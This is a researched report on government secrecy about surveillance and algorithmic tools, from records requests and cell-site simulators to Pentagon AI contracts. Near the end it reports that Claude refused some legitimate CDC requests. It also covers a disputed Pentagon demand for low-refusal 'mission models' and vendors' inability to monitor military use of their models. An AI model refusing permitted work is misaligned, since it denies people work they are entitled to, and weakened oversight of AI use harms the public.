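The law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 public-records requests to agencies in 23 states for *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). The requests concerned six programs that make predictions for governments in fields such as criminal justice and child welfare. Brauneis and Goodman wanted to find out what policy choices each program contained and whether it was useful and fair, but in almost every case they could not. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how its developers had built it.

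Brauneis and Goodman found that agencies and contractors claimed trade-secret protection too broadly, but concluded that a bigger obstacle was that many agencies had no useful records to disclose. These agencies had not recorded the program's goals or how they had tested it, and had not required the contractor to explain how it worked. Stricter limits on trade-secret claims would not have helped with those requests.

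The study is now eight years old and covered prominent programs instead of a random sample. Sanders, Stewart and Molchanov (2024) later studied a related question in *Is It Just Dumb Luck?*, analysing the laws that govern access to records about plate readers, gunshot detectors and similar technology. They found that officials regularly rely on exemptions, often the one for law enforcement, even in states that define public records broadly.

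Selin and Butcher (2024) sent the same public-records request to 248 state agencies and compared their responses. The request did not concern algorithms. The strictness of a state's law only partly explained what agencies released. An agency's leadership, function and policy mission also made a difference. Two sheriffs with the same vendor and the same records law may therefore respond differently to the same request.

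### Two European rulings

European Union law lets an institution withhold documents to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. American requesters cannot make that public-interest argument under Exemption 4, as Seife learned.

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, tested the European rule with a request about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that tried out an AI "video lie detector" on travellers. The European Research Executive Agency refused much of the request. His *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* reports that his first lawsuit forced the release of many documents, some redacted. The judges let the agency keep other material secret to protect commercial interests.

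Breyer appealed to get the rest, arguing that the public needed to know about such technology from the start of the research. The Court of Justice rejected his appeal on 7 September 2023. DeBandt's *Breyer Case* treats whether there was an overriding public interest as a central question in the appeal. A requester in Europe can at least argue that such an interest exists, but Breyer's loss shows that controversial technology and public funding are not always enough to establish it.

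Spain's Supreme Court gave the public interest more weight in a case about BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for an electricity discount intended for poorer and more vulnerable households. After the government made everyone reapply, the number of people receiving the discount fell from 2.4 million to about 1.5 million, though an estimated 4.5 million were eligible. Rejected applicants contacted Civio, a non-profit in Madrid. One was a retired widow who should have qualified whatever her income, according to FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026). Her case suggested a mistake in the program's rules, though low take-up could have other causes.

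Civio asked for the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted only part of the request, and lower courts agreed that intellectual-property rights justified withholding the code (Tribunal Supremo, 2024). The Tribunal Supremo agreed to hear the appeal in 2024, and in September 2025 its *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) ordered the government to provide the code.

The judges accepted that intellectual property and public security can justify secrecy, but required the government to show that withholding the code was proportionate. The government had made only general claims about its rights, while Civio wanted to check whether vulnerable people were losing help the law promised them. The code contained no applicants' personal data. On security, the judges reasoned that disclosure could encourage officials to design the software more carefully and let outsiders find unnoticed weaknesses.

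The ruling went further than any of the American public-records decisions described here. But the government owned the rights to BOSCO, so the judges did not have to weigh the business a private company could lose if competitors saw its code. A court asked to release a vendor's program would face that harder question. Exemption 4 would not have covered BOSCO, because it protects only information from outside the federal government.

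The decision also binds only Spanish authorities. France passed a law in 2016 that treats source code as a government document, but its courts have blocked access in some cases. A Dutch court refused to release the code of an app that shows parliamentary debates. According to *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), Civio was preparing new requests in Spain in August 2026, based on the BOSCO judgment, for algorithms used in social security and public employment services.

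## When is secrecy justified, and which remedies have worked?

Police and vendors have good reason to keep some things secret. A suspect who knows where a camera is can drive around it, and a rival with a copy of a program can sell it. But agencies and vendors have used these concerns to justify hiding much more, including from judges. The FBI's simulator agreements have been public for more than a decade, so we can check some of the arguments for secrecy against what has happened since.

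### Will suspects change their behaviour?

The FBI usually argues that suspects who understand a simulator will evade it. Police have often added that the suspects are terrorists. Michigan's state police applied for simulator equipment in 2006 to track terrorists, and Tacoma's police cited the threat of improvised bombs. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found no evidence that Tacoma's device had ever prevented a bombing. Records from Tallahassee showed hundreds of routine uses and no terrorism investigations. Cato also argues that serious traffickers and terrorists stopped trusting their phones long ago, but it infers this mostly from the same local records.

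Police use of cell-site simulators after the exposure is better evidence. Newspapers had explained how the device worked by the spring of 2015, yet five years later police still asked the FBI to use one to find a man wanted for several murders. A phone has to contact a tower to be useful, so a suspect can reliably defeat the device only by switching the phone off or giving it up. Some suspects probably did, and nobody has counted the arrests that police lost as a result, but public knowledge did not make simulators useless.

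The argument is much stronger for methods that depend on a hidden flaw. The FBI's leaked hacking tool stopped working because developers could fix the flaw for every user at once. Grayshift would presumably lose a phone-unlocking method in the same way if Apple learned of it. Even then, the risk of countermeasures doesn't justify hiding a method from a judge reading a sealed warrant application, because the suspect can't read the application.

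### The jigsaw argument

The FBI also argues that harmless facts become harmful in combination. Thompson's *The FBI Really Doesn't Want the Public to Know About This Surveillance* quotes an agreement in which the Bureau warned that even "innocuous information" would let adversaries "accumulate information and draw conclusions" about the technology. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which let the CIA withhold the identities of researchers it had used as sources.

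The reasoning is sound for some records. One entry in a plate reader's log reveals little, but a complete set would show a smuggler which roads have no readers. But any fact could be harmful when combined with others, so an official who relies on the argument never has to name a particular harm, and a judge can never be sure that a fact is safe to release.

Thompson replies that adversaries already had most of the information. Companies in Canada, Israel and elsewhere make simulators, any engineer can read the mobile-phone standards, and hobbyists can build a device for as little as $1,000. In the agreement Thompson describes, the FBI itself also let police confirm that they had a simulator, that it could identify and locate phones, and that it might disrupt other phones nearby. The FBI could still ask for a case to be dismissed, but from those few facts the Baltimore judge in *Andrews* would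 have known that the police wanted more than a list of phone numbers.

A judge could accept the jigsaw argument provided the agency explains, in private if necessary, what the missing piece would reveal and why adversaries do not already have it. Officials already have to describe the damage disclosure would cause when they classify information.

### Would companies stop building the tools?

*The Missing Algorithm*, a *Michigan Law Review* note, accepts that trade secrecy encourages innovation but argues that courts have favoured the owners of trade secrets too heavily over defendants. Software companies have a particular reason to rely on secrecy. A patent protects an invention in exchange for publishing it, but the Supreme Court's 2014 *Alice* decision made software patents harder to get, as the legal blog Written Description notes. A company may decide not to develop a program if it can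 neither patent it nor keep it secret.

Natalie Ram, a law professor, replies that secrecy is only one way of rewarding developers. Governments can also offer prizes, research grants, tax credits or exclusive contracts, and can require disclosure in return. They have the leverage to do this because police, prosecutors and courts are almost the only customers for these tools. The public pays for the development anyway, so governments could pay more, or sign longer contracts, for programs that outsiders may examine. Cybergenetics, for example, received four federal small-business grants between 1997 and 2000, at least two of which appear to have supported TrueAllele. Some rival DNA programs have public source code, so secrecy is evidently not essential to developing one.

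Ram wants disclosure to reach the public, not just one defendant's expert, and to happen before police use the tool on anyone. If an error is found before the sale, the tool can be revised before the error can ruin a prosecution. Legislators and purchasing officials can demand early disclosure, but judges cannot, because they rule only on the cases in front of them. Ram still expects that judges will have to act first, because an agency that has already bought a tool has little reason to look for its faults.

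Nobody has tested how much extra vendors would charge for giving up secrecy. A government offering a prize has to guess what an invention will be worth, and a single sheriff has little bargaining power. Ram's argument is also weaker for products sold mainly to private customers, because public buyers don't pay for most of the development.

Disputes over access also cause problems. The American Judges Association's *Professor Ram Should Have Written This Article Years Ago* (2017) reports that after litigation over the source code of breath testers, many police forces switched to blood tests. Laboratories were not ready for them, and judges began getting calls every night for blood-test warrants. One manufacturer, CMI, at first refused to hand over its code even after a court had imposed more than $500,000 in sanctions. These problems arose from fighting about access when police already depended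 on the machines, which supports Ram's case for settling the terms before a purchase.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

Someone who reads a program's code may find a way to break into it or falsify its results. Thompson answers this concern with the example of encryption. The US government chose its current standard, AES, through an open contest, and its safety depends on users keeping their keys secret, not on hiding the method. The comparison is fair for software that many specialists study, but it is less reassuring for an obscure police database, where an attacker might be the only person who reads the code. Security researchers usually handle this risk by telling the company about a flaw privately and publishing after the company has had weeks or months to fix it, which does not require permanent secrecy.

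Reading the code of some forensic tools would give a suspect little help in evading them. A suspect who has read TrueAllele's code still cannot change the DNA he left on a gun. New Jersey kept using the Alcotest for years after outside experts had read its software.

### What can reasonably stay secret?

The arguments for secrecy are strongest for a tool's technical workings and the details of a live operation, and much weaker for the tool's existence, legal basis and error rate.

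Police can justify hiding a phone trace from a suspect until they arrest him, because he could evade them if he knew about it. That does not justify hiding the trace at his trial, or hiding the purchase of the tracking equipment from a council. An intelligence service may have a better reason than the police to hide that a capability exists, because a foreign government that learns someone can read its codes will change them. Legislators and judges with authorised access can still know about the capability.

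Secrecy is hardest to justify for a tool's legal basis. Knowing whether police need a warrant to use a cell-site simulator does not help anyone evade the device, and nobody can argue that the rule is wrong without knowing what it is.

An overall error rate doesn't help a suspect evade a face-matching program, but a detailed breakdown might show which glasses or camera angles defeat it. An agency can publish the overall rate and give the breakdown to defence experts under a protective order.

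The Erie County agreement nearly reversed these priorities, since it let police reveal a simulator's results but not its use.

### The Justice Department's warrant policy

In September 2015 the Department of Justice told its agencies, including the FBI, to get a search warrant before using a cell-site simulator. It allowed exceptions for emergencies and for rare cases in which the law does not require a warrant and getting one would be impracticable. The second exception requires approval from senior officials, and the department counts how often it is used.

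Under the policy, agents should also tell the judge in general terms that the device will make bystanders' phones transmit their identifiers, that it may interrupt service, and how they plan to delete bystanders' data. The Baltimore application in *Andrews* had mentioned none of this. The same rules apply when federal agents use a simulator to help local police.

Agents looking for a known phone must delete all the data once they find it, and at least once a day. When they are trying to identify an unknown phone, they have up to 30 days to delete it. Deletion protects bystanders, but it destroys the evidence of how many people the search affected. Each agency audits its own deletions and collects annual figures on use, but the policy does not require it to publish them.

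The policy creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a defendant cannot get evidence excluded just because agents ignored it. It also does not bind local police departments using their own equipment. The House Oversight Committee's *Law Enforcement Use of Cell Site Simulation Technologies* found that no uniform standards governed local police.

The best evidence on compliance comes from the Department of Homeland Security, which adopted a similar policy that year. Its inspector general found in a 2023 audit that agents had obtained the required search warrants in the cases reviewed, according to HSToday. But EPIC (2023), the privacy group that had sued for the FBI's template, reported that the Secret Service and immigration investigators "illegally used" simulators without a court order. Both accounts can be right because the failures happened in emergencies, when agents can act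 without a warrant but federal law still requires them to apply for a pen-register order within 48 hours.

EPIC says that agents misread the statute and their own policies. Thompson adds that one county judge allowed a series of uses without an order, believing none was necessary. The Record's *Secret Service, ICE carried out illegal stingray surveillance, government watchdog says* dates the violations to 2020 and 2021, five years after the policy took effect.

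The audit suggests that an internal policy can change routine practice, at least when an inspector can read the case files. The Justice Department's policy did not end parallel construction, however. The FBI's "lead purposes only" terms came later, in 2020, and it may be possible to follow both. A federal agent can describe the simulator fully to the judge who issues the warrant, while local police build the trial case on other evidence. The policy does not separately require anyone to tell the defendant.

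### Washington State's simulator law

Washington's legislature passed a stricter rule in 2015, after a newspaper revealed what Tacoma's police had been hiding from judges. *Pen registers, trap and trace devices, cell site simulator devices* requires a court order to specify the area the cell site simulator will cover, every category of data it will collect from the target, whether it will also collect bystanders' data, and what disruption it may cause. Police must delete bystanders' data immediately and may not use it. A companion section, *Collecting, using electronic data or metadata* (2015), requires consent, a warrant or a recognised legal exception.

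Unlike the federal policy, the law has penalties. If police use a simulator in an emergency and do not get an order within 48 hours, prosecutors cannot use the information as evidence. An officer who knowingly fails to apply for the order commits a crime. The law does not apply to federal agents, as The Stranger pointed out when the governor signed it.

The public still learns little, because orders stay sealed until a judge decides otherwise and the monthly reports that police must send to the state's court administrator cover only emergency uses.

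Community leaders in Tacoma requested records to find out whether the police were obeying the new law. They received an inadequate response and sued in 2016 with help from the ACLU of Washington. Judge G. Helen Whitener ruled in 2018 that the city had not searched properly and had withheld or delayed 11 documents. According to the ACLU, a detective said under oath that officers continued to leave simulators out of their case reports to keep the public from finding out. The city had to pay $311,607, the ACLU of Washington (2021) reported. In a separate case, another judge had already fined the city $50,000 for blacking out most of its nondisclosure agreement, according to Ruud's *Tacoma hit with $50,000 fine plus legal fees over Stingray nondisclosure agreement* (2017).

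The statute controls what officers tell a judge before a search, but not what they write in their reports afterwards. The lawsuits exposed that gap but did not establish whether Tacoma's applications to judges met the new standard. Privacy SOS's *Transparency around stingray use in Tacoma leads to accountability* reports that local judges had already tightened their own rules, so any improvement may be only partly due to the law.

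### Votes by city councils

Oakland, California, passed one of the strongest local ordinances in 2018. City agencies need the council's approval before they buy or borrow surveillance technology, even if it is free. The ordinance also voids any conflicting term in a later contract, explicitly including nondisclosure agreements. An ordinance like this would have required votes on Palantir's gift to New Orleans and on Baltimore's donated plane. But it cannot force the FBI to lend a cell-site simulator on better terms, so a city may have to choose between getting the device and following its own rules.

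Other cities have had trouble keeping such rules in force. San Diego's 2022 ordinance covered equipment already in use, and the city had hundreds of technologies to review. The council narrowed the ordinance in 2024. San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019 and required the city's legislators to approve other surveillance tools. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other police forces to run face searches for them. In March 2024, voters approved a measure letting police try new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy for it.

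The voters were entitled to make that choice, and they made it openly. The requests to other police forces are a more serious weakness, because legislators who control purchases may not hear about it when one force does another a favour.

### New York's POST Act

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, normally 90 days before they start using it, and to take public comments, but it does not let the city council reject a tool. The police department's inspector general audits these policies every year (New York City Department of Investigation, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report Assessing*, 2022).

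The first audit, in November 2022, found that the police had "largely complied", according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys*. But the inspector general also said it could not audit the policies properly, partly because their language was so generic (City & State, 2023). The police had published the documents the Act required, but those documents did not give an auditor enough to check.

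The police also found a way around the 90-day wait. The Act lets them amend an existing policy without 90 days' notice when they acquire "enhancements" to a technology it covers, and in April 2023 they classed newly announced tools as enhancements. The inspector general's second review, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), examined five technologies introduced in 2023, including a remotely operated robot called Digidog, and repeated the earlier criticism. Yet the police could evidently follow the full procedure when they chose to, since they published a new draft policy for the mayor's planned test of gun scanners in the subway in 2024, according to City & State (2024).

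A third review, in December 2024, compared the police department's drone policy with its practice. amNewYork reported that officers were flying drones more often but had not followed the rules on supervision or the chain of command. An outsider who read only the published policy would have misunderstood how the police used drones.

The police accepted 21 of the 24 recommendations that the inspector general made in 2024 on all subjects, according to the New York City Department of Investigation. But the police may accept a recommendation without carrying it out, and the Act does not let the inspector general stop them from using a tool in the meantime. The Act has been more useful for finding violations than for preventing them.

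### Idaho's risk tools and California's police reports

Idaho passed a law in 2019 on tools that estimate whether a defendant awaiting trial will miss court or commit another crime. Under the law, the public can inspect and test the data and documents that developers used to build and validate a tool, and a defendant can see the calculations behind his own score. Developers and users cannot invoke trade secrecy to resist discovery of the validation material. This approach is unusual, since about two thirds of states have a trade-secret privilege in their evidence rules, according to Written Description. Idaho's law comes close to what Wexler wants for all criminal cases.

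Idaho's law applies only to decisions before trial. It would not have helped Eric Loomis, whose score appeared at sentencing, or Martell Chubbs, who wanted to examine DNA software. Its effect is hard to measure because no prominent case has tested it. The risk factors and weights of one leading pretrial tool, the Public Safety Assessment, are already public. Laura and John Arnold, who financed Baltimore's plane, paid for the tool's development through their foundation. That fits Ram's argument that a developer with another source of money does not need secrecy, but Idaho may therefore have banned a secrecy claim that few developers of these tools would have made.

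California's SB 524 requires police to state in a report that AI helped write it, and the officer must sign the report. Axon's change to Draft One suggests that a statute covering many customers can get a vendor to make a change that no single department had obtained. The law took effect only in January 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether officers follow it. The AI drafts will mostly help defence lawyers, because California's public-records law lets police withhold their investigative files.

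### Showing the secret to a few people

Judges can also use a **protective order** to let a few people examine a secret without making it public. A defence expert can then test software thoroughly, but the public may learn only how the judge ruled. Judge Caproni let an expert see the code of New York City's DNA program, but others could not study it until she lifted the order 15 months later.

In a **private review**, the judge reads the material alone. This worked well in the Erie County case because the documents were short and in ordinary English. A judge cannot test 170,000 lines of code that way, and the other side is not there to point out what is missing. The public sees the decision and whatever reasons the judge can give without revealing the secret.

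**Security-cleared lawyers and experts** can see classified evidence, but they usually cannot discuss it with the defendant, who may be the only person able to say that it is wrong. Britain uses "special advocates", cleared lawyers who represent a person's interests in closed hearings but generally cannot speak to that person after seeing the secret material. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that detainees must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. The public and press still cannot attend the closed hearings.

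The **Classified Information Procedures Act** of 1980 sets out how American federal courts handle classified evidence in criminal cases. Congress wanted to stop defendants from escaping trial by threatening to reveal secrets. The procedure works like this:

1. Prosecutors can show the judge classified material privately and ask permission to remove parts of it, summarise it, or admit the facts that it would prove.
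2. The defence must say before trial which classified information it expects to reveal, and the judge decides what is relevant and admissible.
3. The government can offer a summary or an admission in place of that information. The judge accepts it only if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
4. If no substitute is good enough and the Attorney General still refuses disclosure, the judge can exclude a witness's testimony, decide an issue against the government, or dismiss charges.

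The FBI's simulator agreements also provided for dropping cases to protect a secret, but left that decision to the Bureau. Under the Act, a judge decides, and the government's case is weaker if it keeps the secret. State judges can impose a similar consequence using their ordinary powers. When a Baltimore detective cited a nondisclosure agreement while testifying, Judge Barry Williams threatened him with contempt and said, "You don't have a non-disclosure agreement with the court," according to the Cato Institute.

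Substitutes for disclosure are good at settling known questions. EPIC describes a federal fraud case in Arizona in which agents used a simulator to locate Daniel Rigmaiden's wireless card. To avoid handing over documents about the device, the government offered to concede that, if Rigmaiden had a reasonable expectation of privacy, the operation was intrusive enough to be a search. His lawyers would then not have needed the technical details to argue that point. But a summary cannot reveal an error that its writers do not know about or do not consider important. New York's DNA laboratory thought its data-dropping function was too minor to report, so its own summary would probably have left the function out.

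The Act also covers only classified information in federal prosecutions, so it does not apply to a sheriff's agreement with a vendor. Even when the Act applies, the public may see neither the original evidence nor its substitute.

| Remedy | Who must act | What is disclosed | How it is enforced | Known failures or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy (2015) | Federal agents and prosecutors | Simulator's general function and effects, to the judge | Supervisors and internal audits | No enforceable right; a similar policy failed in emergencies |
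| Washington simulator law (2015) | Police and judges | Area, data and effect on bystanders, to the judge | Exclusion of evidence and criminal penalty in emergencies | Sealed orders; Tacoma officers left use out of reports |
| Local ordinances | Agencies and council | Proposed tools and policies, to council and public | Council vote; void secrecy terms | Review backlogs; searches through other forces |
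| New York POST Act (2020) | Police and inspector general | Policies and audit findings, to the public | Publicity and recommendations | Generic policies; "enhancements" |
| Idaho law (2019) | Developers and users of pretrial tools | Validation records, to the public; own score, to the defendant | Courts reject trade-secret claims | Pretrial tools only; little tested |
| California SB 524 (2025) | Police | AI use, in the report; first draft, kept for later requests | Mainly challenges in individual cases | Too new to judge; drafts mostly not public |
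| Protective order | Judge | Software or records, to named experts | Court sanctions | Findings may stay secret |
| Private review | Judge | Full material, to the judge alone | Judge orders release or refuses it | No opposing expert |
| Classified Information Procedures Act (1980) | Prosecutors and judge | Summary or admission, to the defence | Lost evidence, issues or charges | Federal criminal cases only; unknown errors stay hidden |

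## What do government contracts for frontier AI reveal and conceal?

Many of the remedies for vendor secrecy let outsiders read documents such as contracts or audits. Few such documents are public for the frontier models that the American armed forces use, and the most informative ones come from lawsuits. A news outlet sued to get the contracts, and Anthropic, one of the vendors, sued twice after a dispute with the Pentagon over what its contract should forbid.

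### From prototypes to classified networks

In July 2025 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War) made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies would help develop AI workflows for national-security missions. They agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

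The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, since March 2025. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave the public, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months with those limits in place and gave it a Top Secret clearance.

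The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put similar language in every AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

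Hegseth objected to giving a vendor any "veto power" over the military. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic is unelected and a commander cannot always wait for a supplier's permission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

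On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The same day, OpenAI signed an agreement covering classified networks. Google and xAI soon reached their own agreements.

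### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August 2026 the California judge ruled for the company on the first designation and the wider bans, calling them unlawful retaliation for its criticism of the government. The Pentagon gave its whole written rationale in a four-page memorandum by Michael and did not say in its letters to Congress what milder measures it had considered. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

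Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September. That case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Two of the three judges found "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in military systems as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority considered it Hegseth's responsibility to balance the risks of new technology.

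Part of the majority's concern would apply to any vendor. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in the California case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government said it no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press.

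In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its Pentagon case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but the California ruling has removed the wider bans.

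A win for Anthropic may come too late to change what the armed forces use. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other vendors, Michael told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That included all work on Maven, a Palantir system that helps the military find targets and now offers models from OpenAI and xAI. On the Pentagon's unclassified portal, officials can use ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

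### What OpenAI published

OpenAI published extracts from its agreement the day after signing it, and added more on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines". The company says its technology will not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions.

The contract language that OpenAI quoted is narrower. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon's policy allowed a weapon to fire without human control, this language would not prohibit it. OpenAI also relies on a technical barrier. It supplies the model only through the cloud, and says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself.

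OpenAI also says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen its limits. In the published passages, only the directive on autonomous weapons is cited with a date that would fix a particular version. An unpublished clause may fix the versions of the others.

The March additions prohibit "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. They also prohibit "deliberate" tracking of Americans with personal data that the government has bought. With its lawyers' approval, the Defense Intelligence Agency had already bought warrantless access to Americans' phone locations, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. But a former Pentagon official told the outlet that the word "intentional" was a loophole. Agencies have long collected Americans' data while watching foreigners, and maintained that this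 is legal.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement, but it quoted no clause to that effect. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract contained one. He co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not neutral. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer who filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, said OpenAI could settle the matter only by releasing the contract. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national-security chief, told one questioner that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language".

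### What the lawsuit added

The Intercept sued for the contracts under FOIA with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, and described them in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The pages cover the July 2025 agreements with all four companies and some later amendments. The only contract for classified networks in them is OpenAI's.

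The official announcements in 2025 had given little detail about what the companies would do, but the contracts describe a close exchange of information. The Pentagon could give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would advise on strategy, brief officials on their models and take part in simulated scenarios with them.

The companies also promised "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers their future models might pose. The Pentagon's request was sensible, since the companies see new models first. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and she wanted independent assessors to do it instead.

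The amendments show that the projects grew, but the government blacked out the descriptions of its new purchases. It cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, and Exemption 4 covers the latter. Records of how well the models performed may be just as hard to get. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that ordinary procurement rules require officials to report on each contractor's performance at least once a year, and that the government does not release these reports under FOIA.

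The release adds to OpenAI's own account on three points that an auditor would care about:

| Subject | What OpenAI published | What the lawsuit added | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff | Engineers and safety researchers with clearances are "in the loop" | Engineers can work in combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings" | What they can see, and whether they can stop a use |
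| Checking the limits | OpenAI can "independently verify" its red lines | The contract has a section headed "System Oversight" | The whole text of that section |
| Special models | OpenAI does not supply "guardrails off" models | The contract has a section on testing and refining "Mission Models" | The whole text of that section |

OpenAI published its promises, but the government redacted "System Oversight", the section most likely to explain how anyone checks them. The title could mean that OpenAI monitors the Pentagon's use, that the Pentagon monitors the model, or both.

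The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. The government had not yet released their classified-network contracts, so it is unclear whether those companies agreed to less oversight.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One of the heavily redacted documents, amendment P00003 to OpenAI's 2025 agreement, became a problem for both the Pentagon and OpenAI. It required OpenAI to test and refine "mission models", which it defined as models designed for national-security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A model refuses when it declines to do what the user asked.

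The government's explanation changed several times, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*:

1. The Pentagon released the document in answer to a request that expressly excluded drafts. Nothing on it identified it as a draft.
2. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it was the signed and final version.
3. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
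4. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure. He promised a full account and then stopped replying.
5. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version. The correct one would follow, but the lawyer could not say when.
6. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the language, OpenAI rejected it and the Pentagon took it out. "OpenAI has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates,'" its spokesman said.

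Another document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003 that day. This is consistent with either account, because the signatures do not prove which text the parties signed. The Pentagon spokesman's statement would also be true if OpenAI had accepted the phrase on 6 February and the two sides had dropped it three weeks later. OpenAI's denial contradicts this, but outsiders cannot check it.

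The simplest check would be the agreement of 27 February, but the government redacted all of the text under the section with the same heading, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". Officials may have good reason to hide which national-security problems they want to test models on. A one-sentence definition of "mission models" would reveal much less, and releasing it could settle what the current contract requires. The Pentagon would also have to produce the version it calls correct to settle what OpenAI accepted on 6 February.

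An outsider can safely conclude that the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses, because OpenAI's explanation confirms it. The documents do not establish whether OpenAI agreed or how often the models now in use refuse. They show that the government's lawyer could not reliably say which version of a contract was in force. An auditor would therefore need to get the signed text from both parties and compare the copies.

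The phrase is also ambiguous. Khlaaf read it as "little or no safeguards". A milder reading is possible, because safeguards designed for the public can interfere with legitimate government work. In 2025 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that anyone considered the fix dangerous. A low refusal rate can result from removing false alarms or from removing real limits. To find out which, a tester would have to try both legitimate and prohibited requests.

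### Can vendors see how the armed forces use their models?

Anthropic could see almost nothing of how the military used Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the system worked because the Pentagon had justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from that claim. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic delivered a finished model and could not change it, shut it down or read the requests that military users typed. The commercial version of Claude includes software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov only recorded a risk score for each request, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

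The two prohibitions in Anthropic's terms were therefore only contractual promises. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, the company would not have found out unless someone told them.

Amodei's public statements fit this evidence. On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei in June 2026 whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in that strike, he said he did not know. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in March that American forces were using Claude in the bombing campaign, including to identify targets. That report does not establish that Claude had any part in choosing the school, and Anthropic could not confirm or rule it out.

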